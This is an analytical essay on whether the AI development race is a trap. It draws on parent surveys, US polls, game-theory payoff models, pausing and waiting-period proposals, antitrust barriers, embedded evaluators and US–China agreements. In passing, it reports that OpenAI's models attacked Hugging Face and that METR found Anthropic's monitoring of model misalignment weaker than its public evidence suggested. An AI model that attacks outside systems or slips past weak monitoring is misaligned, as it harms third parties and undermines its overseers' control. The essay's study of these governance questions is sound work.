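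The experimenters also varied what parents knew about the risks. All the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. A randomly chosen half also read that high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. That finding came from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish students.

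| | Told only of benefits | Also told of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief about AI's effect on thinking skills | Positive | Negative |
| Effect on what parents would pay | – | Close to zero |
| Would prefer that no student could use AI | 44% | 57% |

The warning changed what parents believed and what they wanted for all students, but it did not change what they would pay for their own child or make them less responsive to other teenagers' use. In the second experiment, which left out the message about benefits, the warning had a somewhat larger but still small effect on what parents would pay.

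Parents may have taken other families' use as evidence that AI works, much as managers in the European experiment on firms may have learned from their competitors. If so, their support for a ban should fall as more teenagers use AI. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two follow-ups, and support did not fall significantly in either. One follow-up also asked about the quality of the AI product, and parents did not rate it significantly higher as use rose. The follow-ups had only 200 and 674 participants, so they could have missed a modest change, but pressure looks like the better explanation.

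### What kind of trap the parents are in

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' position to a prisoner's dilemma, but their results only partly fit that description. In one follow-up, most parents said they would not let their child use AI if other children did not, which is how a player in an assurance game would answer. But parents would pay about $18 for a subscription when only a fifth of teenagers used AI. Extending the trend in a straight line to zero use gives about $15, half of the highest figure. Parents may have valued the subscription for its own sake or for the advantage it would give their child over others.

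The evidence of a trap is also weaker than in the social media study. The students had money at stake in their answer to the second question, while the parents only said whether they would prefer that no student used AI. The parents' two answers concern different things, since a parent could refuse the premium plan and still let a child use a free one. Most parents who had read only about benefits did not want a ban.

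Some parents preferred a ban but let their own teenager use AI, and the experimenters asked them why. About 20 per cent mentioned that non-users would fall behind, more than gave any other kind of reason. Bursztyn and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because people do not list every motive in an open answer. Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* goes further and describes parents as seeing AI more as a social necessity than as a benefit. Yet most parents in the main experiment did see a benefit, as 78 per cent agreed that AI would help their child now but worried about its long-term effects.

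### How far parents can stand for companies or states

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that firms and countries face the same pressure. For instance, a firm might invest in unprofitable data centres because it fears falling behind others that invest. They did not test this, and the comparison fits some actors better than others.

Parents most resemble workers competing for a promotion. In both cases there are many small rivals, AI offers a short-term advantage, and nobody can change overall use by holding back. Businesses that buy AI are also fairly similar to parents. Their managers answered something like the first question in the European experiment, but nobody asked them whether they would prefer that no firm in their industry had AI.

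Leading developers differ from parents in more important ways. A large developer that slows down can lead its rivals to slow down too, as some formal models predict, whereas a single parent cannot affect how other families behave. Parents expect the long-term harm to fall on their own child, but much of the harm from a developer's haste would fall on strangers, and the developer earns money from going ahead. If parents hardly respond to a warning about their own children, developers might respond even less.

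OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest the opposite. But OpenAI was dealing with its own models' behaviour and the victims of a breach, while the parents read one paragraph about a distant study. The comparison with parents is even weaker for governments. They can negotiate with one another, and they could lose a war if they misjudge a rival, whereas the parents risked a place in the class rankings.

### What the American public wants

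Polls address the second question more closely than the first, because they ask people what should happen to AI in general. Three polls have asked similar questions within a year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the polling centre AP-NORC carried out between 24 and 28 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September and asked what AI companies in the United States should do. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news lists all the answers to that question in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

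| Poll | Too fast, or should slow or stop | About right, or keep the pace | Too slow, or should speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 77% | 14% | 5% |

The first two polls found almost the same share of people who thought AI was moving too fast, although the breach at OpenAI and the public calls for pacing came between them. Opinion may have changed little, or the difference in wording may hide a change, since Pew also let people say they were not sure. Majorities of both parties held this view in the AP-NORC poll, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

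Far fewer people want a stop. The 77 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll consists of 47 per cent who wanted companies to slow down and 30 per cent who wanted them to stop developing powerful systems, but only until someone could evaluate their safety. A survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete, and many hoped it would lead to medical discoveries. There is good evidence that most Americans want AI to come more slowly, but it is false that none of them want it.

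It is less clear what Americans would want if China did not slow down. Quinnipiac asked only about American companies and did not specify what others would be doing. In the same poll, according to elbalad.news, 69 per cent said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least 46 per cent must have wanted both competition with China and a slowdown or stop at home. They may think the American lead is large enough for both, or may never have had to choose between them.

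When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed, most people usually choose caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading in innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, who could not see why competition with China had to mean "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

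But CBS News found that most Americans thought their country must develop AI faster than China does. The Fox News question also made caution easy to choose, because voters could favour a "careful approach" without accepting that China would take the lead. Pollsters could do better by asking the same people whether American companies should slow down if Chinese companies did not, and then whether both should slow down under an agreement that each side could verify. People who answered no to the first question and yes to the second would be in the position that officials describe.

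These polls cover one country, and respondents give up nothing by answering. But ordinary people have less reason than executives or politicians to misstate what they want, because they aren't selling a product or trying to win an election on the issue.

### What the other actors want

Leaders of AI developers have answered the second question publicly. Those who endorsed pacing in September mostly want everyone to slow down, not stop, and their companies kept releasing models. A trap would produce this combination, but the executives, unlike the students, staked no money on their statements.

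The employees who signed the July petition want a slowdown that binds all developers. Signing was voluntary, so the petition is weak evidence of the views of colleagues who did not sign.

Investors have given no comparable answer, but share prices give some indication of what they want. If AI shares fell in September because of the talk of a joint slowdown, investors do not want one, at least as investors. The same people may want something different as parents or voters.

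More chief executives of businesses that buy AI told BCG they felt confident than pressured, but this answers only the first question, because an executive caught in the layoff trap could also truthfully report confidence. Workers' answers are similarly limited, because Omni Calculator asked how they would prefer to do their own work, not what they wanted for everybody.

American leaders are divided. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which suggests he would go ahead even if China held back. Speaker Johnson is closer to being trapped by the race, because he accepts some safety measures but fears losing the lead. China's government has not rejected a slowdown, but neither government has said publicly what it would do if it could verify that the other had slowed down.

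The claim that nobody wants this result is therefore too strong. Most Americans, many employees of AI companies and several of the executives who lead them say they would prefer a slower pace. The White House does not, and investors probably do not either.

### Disagreement instead of a trap

The race is a trap only if the people in it are going ahead against their own judgement of what would be best for all. If many of them expect AI to do more good than harm, they are getting roughly what they want, and the people who call the race a trap disagree with them about the technology.

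This objection is right about some actors, but people can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it developed more slowly. Suppose someone values having no advanced AI at 0, rapid development at 5 and slower development at 8. That person expects to benefit from AI even at today's speed, but would still sign an agreement to slow down. Most of the executives who called for pacing talk as if they rank the outcomes this way, and so do the Americans who want medical discoveries but a slower pace. Only someone who ranked rapid development first would be content with the race.

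Some participants can also be trapped while others take part willingly. In the social media study, some users were glad that TikTok existed, and their presence helped to keep the others there. Similarly, an AI developer that sees little danger and races by choice can keep its more worried rivals in the race.

Information about risk can help show whether people go ahead because they expect a benefit or because others are going ahead. Those who expect a benefit should become less keen when they learn of a harm. Those who are following others should keep going but become more willing to accept a rule for all, as the parents did. By this test, OpenAI's pauses look more like the acts of a company following its own judgement, since bad news changed what it did, although it also began to argue for shared standards.

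### Why win a race to catastrophe?

Another objection is that if the danger is real, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that expects its AI to cause a catastrophe gains nothing from building it first, so it would want to stop if its rival did.

A small model with invented payoffs shows when racing leads to a result that nobody wants. If nobody builds powerful AI, two developers each get 0. If one of them builds it safely, that developer gets 1 and the other gets −1. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case both get −*d*. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

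A developer that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *p*) − *pd*. This is more than 0 only if

*p* < 1/(1 + *d*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is lower, but when it is higher each most prefers that neither builds, which makes it an assurance game. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the limit falls to 1 per cent, so even a small risk can change the game.

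The objection is weaker when the rival does build. The developer can then expect −*pd* from racing and −(1 − *p*) − *pd* from holding back. Racing is better by 1 − *p*, because it leaves some chance of winning safely. The developer should hold back only if the probability that its rival will do so is greater than

(1 − *p*)/(*pd*).

| Chance of catastrophe (*d* = 9) | Game | How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back |
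|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| 15% | Assurance game | 63% |
| 20% | Assurance game | 44% |
| 50% | Assurance game | 11% |

So the objection mostly changes the kind of trap rather than removing it. Two developers that each see a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe would both prefer to stop, but if each thinks the other is only 50 per cent likely to stop, both will race. Their problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because each would keep an agreement if it trusted the other to keep it.

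The calculation also assumes that the danger is the same whoever builds the AI. Suppose each developer puts the risk from its own AI at 5 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 30 per cent. Building alone is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, more than the 0 from mutual restraint. Racing against the rival is worth −1.45, and holding back while the rival builds is worth −3.4. Both developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma because each thinks its own AI is safer. Anthropic's argument for joining the race depends on this kind of belief, which any developer can sincerely hold.

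A developer's behavior once it can verify that its rivals have stopped would show which game it is in. If it sees no gain in winning, it will stop too and not restart. If it continues in secret, it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

### An excuse can also be true

The claim that a rival would build AI anyway is convenient for people who profit from building it. It lets companies keep their revenue and employees keep their shares while blaming somebody else for the danger. Sacks made a version of this charge when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down first.

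A convenient reason deserves checking, but it can still be true. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by going ahead, so a company can profit from racing, enjoy having an excuse and still be right that stopping alone would achieve little. The studies of students and parents also show that people with no profit to protect can feel pressure to keep up, including parents who were spending money rather than earning it.

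A company that is trapped in the race should welcome a rule that would also bind its rivals, because the rule removes its reason for racing, and should be willing to give something up to get it. A company that was using its rivals as an excuse would oppose the rule or look for a new reason to continue.

The record so far is mixed. The California safety-testing bill that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against would have applied to competing American developers alike, so domestic rivalry was no reason to oppose it. Competition with China could have been a sincere reason, since a California law cannot slow laboratories in China. By contrast, three months before its rivals' leaders endorsed pacing, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, although it also wants export controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

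A proposal that covered China as well as the United States would be a clearer test, because developers could not point to a major rival outside it. Until they face such a proposal, the best evidence comes from companies that accept a disadvantage before their rivals have agreed to do the same. Anthropic has done this to a modest extent by letting in outside evaluators, who can check its conduct while it still cannot check its rivals'.

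## How the actors could stop together

An AI company willing to slow down if its rivals do can say so before any agreement exists. Such a promise commits it to little, because it has to act only if the others do. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer dismisses Anthropic's June 2026 call for a joint pause on these grounds, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

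### Promises that depend on rivals

An outsider can test a company's conditional promise to stop only if the promise specifies which rivals must act, what they must do, who will confirm it, and what the company will do in response, and by when. "We would support a pause if everyone joined" specifies none of this. A testable version might be "Within 30 days of an outside evaluator confirming that these three companies have stopped training models above a certain size, we will stop too, for as long as they do." If the company carried on regardless, everyone could see that it had broken its promise.

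A promise that takes effect only if every competitor joins gives each of them a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, so it is still not in force 30 years later.

One developer's decision to slow down can lead others to follow if some of them don't require everyone else to slow down first. Suppose two of five developers would each slow down if at least one other did, and the remaining three would do so if at least two, three and four others did, respectively. None of them moves first. But if one of the first two slows down anyway, the other follows, and then the third, fourth and fifth do so in turn. If each developer had required all four others to slow down, no one would have followed the first.

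The promise could also depend on a test result. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause the relevant work, and that other developers should pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme needs a shared definition of failure, which developers still lack.

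The leaders of the main developers have been much vaguer. In January Hassabis tentatively supported a pause, and in June Anthropic proposed one (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), but both positions depended on rivals joining in. In July Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios, but he did not say what OpenAI would do if others slowed down. None of these statements committed a company to a specific action by a specific date.

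Amodei's promise in November had a different condition. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, which depends on the company's own judgement and not on its rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, something other than rivals keeps Anthropic from pausing.

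### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that society might need to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace. People could therefore sign the petition without believing that it was already time to slow down.

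The petition had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The count later reached 1,324, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Mowshowitz reproduces an early tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

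The signatories included senior people such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI conspicuously absent. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition was not a staff revolt against management and may be better evidence of what the companies were willing to say together.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the petition played down the danger. It does not mention extinction, for example. Milder wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also left the companies with nothing to do, as the employees had asked the government to act. In September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to coordinate on pacing, in a letter published by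 the New York State Assembly (2026).

### What made Asilomar easier

Scientists have stopped together before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions, with stricter ones for experiments they judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into formal guidelines in 1976.

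As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium. Berg's letter told them exactly which experiments to avoid, and they could do other work in the meantime. Most worked at universities and depended on a few public funders, which could cut off anyone who ignored the rules. Breaking the moratorium in secret would also have gained them little, because scientists earn credit by publishing. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a secret advance by using it to build its next product.

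When scientists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research at Asilomar in 1975, the commercial biotechnology industry barely existed. Genentech, the first company to build its business on recombinant DNA, was founded the following year. Paul Berg, who helped organize the Asilomar conference, wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach once many scientists worked for private companies. AI developers already have shareholders, customers and computing contracts, so Asilomar is better evidence that experts can agree on precautions than that competing companies can.

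### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei's September essay went further than the petition by proposing that developers slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their faults.

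The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be checked.

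Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

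Musk's version would do little about the danger Amodei described, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It would also leave a few companies with much more powerful AI than everyone else.

| Developer | Steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave evaluators access; delayed its next main training run; moved staff to safety work; began testing a waiting period |
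| OpenAI | Gave evaluators access; paused some training in September; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; promised to publish a measure of its models' progress |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed the White House Accord |
| SpaceXAI | Signed the White House Accord |

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others due to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

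The delay probably gained much less time than that. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic continued its other research, which also drives progress. A company that delays can therefore lose part of its lead while doing little for safety.

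Tech Trenches points out that people outside Anthropic could not check the original date and will not see the new run begin. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can supply some of that evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

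OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organization to delay publication.

Mowshowitz argues that neither company is giving evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Even so, access to unpublished material can change an evaluator's judgement. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was probably low. But after seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

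The value of an inspection depends on how often it would catch a developer that was racing. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is holding back. An evaluator would clear B 95 per cent of the time if it were holding back, and 20 per cent of the time if it were secretly racing. If the evaluator clears B, A should raise its estimate to

(0.4 × 0.95)/(0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 76 per cent.

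In the first assurance game, A needed to be more than 50 per cent sure, so this clean report is enough to make it hold back. In the harsher version, where losing the lead is a disaster, A needed to be 83 per cent sure. A second clean report would raise its estimate to 94 per cent, provided the two evaluators did not make the same mistakes, which they easily could if they saw only what the company selected for them.

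In a prisoner's dilemma, the same reports would not change A's choice, so inspection helps only if it can lead to a penalty or retaliation. Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) about Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties, and that METR has no such power.

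Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine notes that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that METR's findings are biased, but a rival developer might still prefer an evaluator that all the developers had chosen together.

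### Why competitors may not simply agree

Even if evaluators could confirm that everyone was keeping an agreement to slow down, the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good, because buyers usually pay more for less. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an opponent could describe a pacing agreement as one to restrict output or slow innovation.

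An agreement among AI companies to stop may violate antitrust law even if their concern for safety is sincere. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Regulators and courts also have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to go slowly, because a joint delay can harm the public. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled.

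Companies can lawfully slow down individually, lobby together for a law that would slow them all, and do some safety research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limits the damages companies must pay if they have registered the project. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The Act fits a joint project to test models much better than a promise not to train them.

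On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements by four executives. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to support such a claim. The companies also kept releasing models, so it is hard to see what the subscribers lost. But a company that loses an antitrust suit normally pays three times the damage it caused, which may discourage executives from discussing limits at all.

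The law also makes it risky for a company to state precisely what it will do if its rivals slow down. A more precise promise makes it easier for rivals to test the company's sincerity, but it also looks more like an offer. If rivals publicly accept it, a plaintiff has better evidence of an agreement.

Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman said safety work does not have to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

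Officials could issue guidance on which discussions between companies they will not challenge. That would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing, and an American waiver would not protect companies from European competition law. If a government instead ordered every developer to slow down, each would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals.

### From the White House Accord to binding rules

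The closest thing to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company that signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. The accord creates no legal duties, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

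On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have the board committee review their compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these promises are easier to test than the ones about pausing.

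The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It also lacks a common auditor and a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. It may help a joint slowdown mainly by getting auditors into companies whose leaders have promised little else.

Amodei proposed stronger rules on 30 November. He wrote that the law should require the leading developers to assess the risks of each new model, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators in. Under his proposal, the government could block training or release when a model is too dangerous for its safeguards, and developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait, during which it still uses the model for safety and security work.

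A waiting period delays AI's speeding up of AI research, but by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the older model. If the older model lets them work two thirds as fast, a 75-day wait sets them back 25 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are middle values from very wide ranges, but they suggest that the proposal would delay automation by months, not years. Lifland favours a limit on the computing power that developers may use for AI research, the kind of common rule that Gan modelled.

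OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words.

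OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The plan also does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would leave enforcement to the law, while OpenAI's proposal relies on standards that the developers agree on among themselves.

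Critics object that either plan would protect the companies already in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and The American Conservative predicts that new companies could not afford to comply. A $20 million audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

The objection is strongest against rules that every company must follow, but Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the front. A waiting period could even shrink the leader's advantage if it applied to the most capable model but not to rivals still catching up. An agreement to freeze everyone's progress would be much better for the leader. Whom pacing protects therefore depends on the details of the rules, which is a good reason not to let the leading companies write them.

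Officials could also use a power to block training for their own ends. The government gave little explanation when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, and a president could use the same power to reward friendly companies. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent this. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but would still rather trust the government than the companies. Courts could limit abuse by requiring officials to publish their reasons, though a review that took months would itself delay the developer.

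### Agreements between states

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The American and Chinese governments both responded coolly to Amodei's September proposal, but Britain has since offered a forum where they could discuss such a proposal. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact".

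The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not the pace of development. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.

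Amodei's plan has four levels of international agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Amodei compares the third level, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to the Cold War agreements that capped the number of long-range missiles.

The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not reliably detect them from a distance. A treaty on AI might likewise have to begin with what outsiders can count, such as chips and large data centres. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on hardware would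 gradually weaken.

The larger the leader's lead, the more time inspectors have to detect cheating. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and both countries agree to work at half speed. If China secretly continued at full speed, it would gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. Under a full pause, it would catch up after six months, so a stricter agreement needs faster inspection. If inspectors uncovered the cheating within three months, the United States would still be ahead in either case and could resume full-speed work.

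The example assumes that a country could hide an effort of that size. A secret project with a small share of the country's chips would move more slowly, perhaps more slowly than the permitted work. China would face the same danger, since it would have to trust that American companies and intelligence agencies were not running secret projects, and it would start from behind.

Export controls can lengthen the American lead and so give inspectors more time. But The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a trailing country stops exploiting the leader's pause when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore help an agreement more than restricting chip sales would. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence with Beijing.

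Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead is much shorter than that. He proposes that the United States pause AI research immediately, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.
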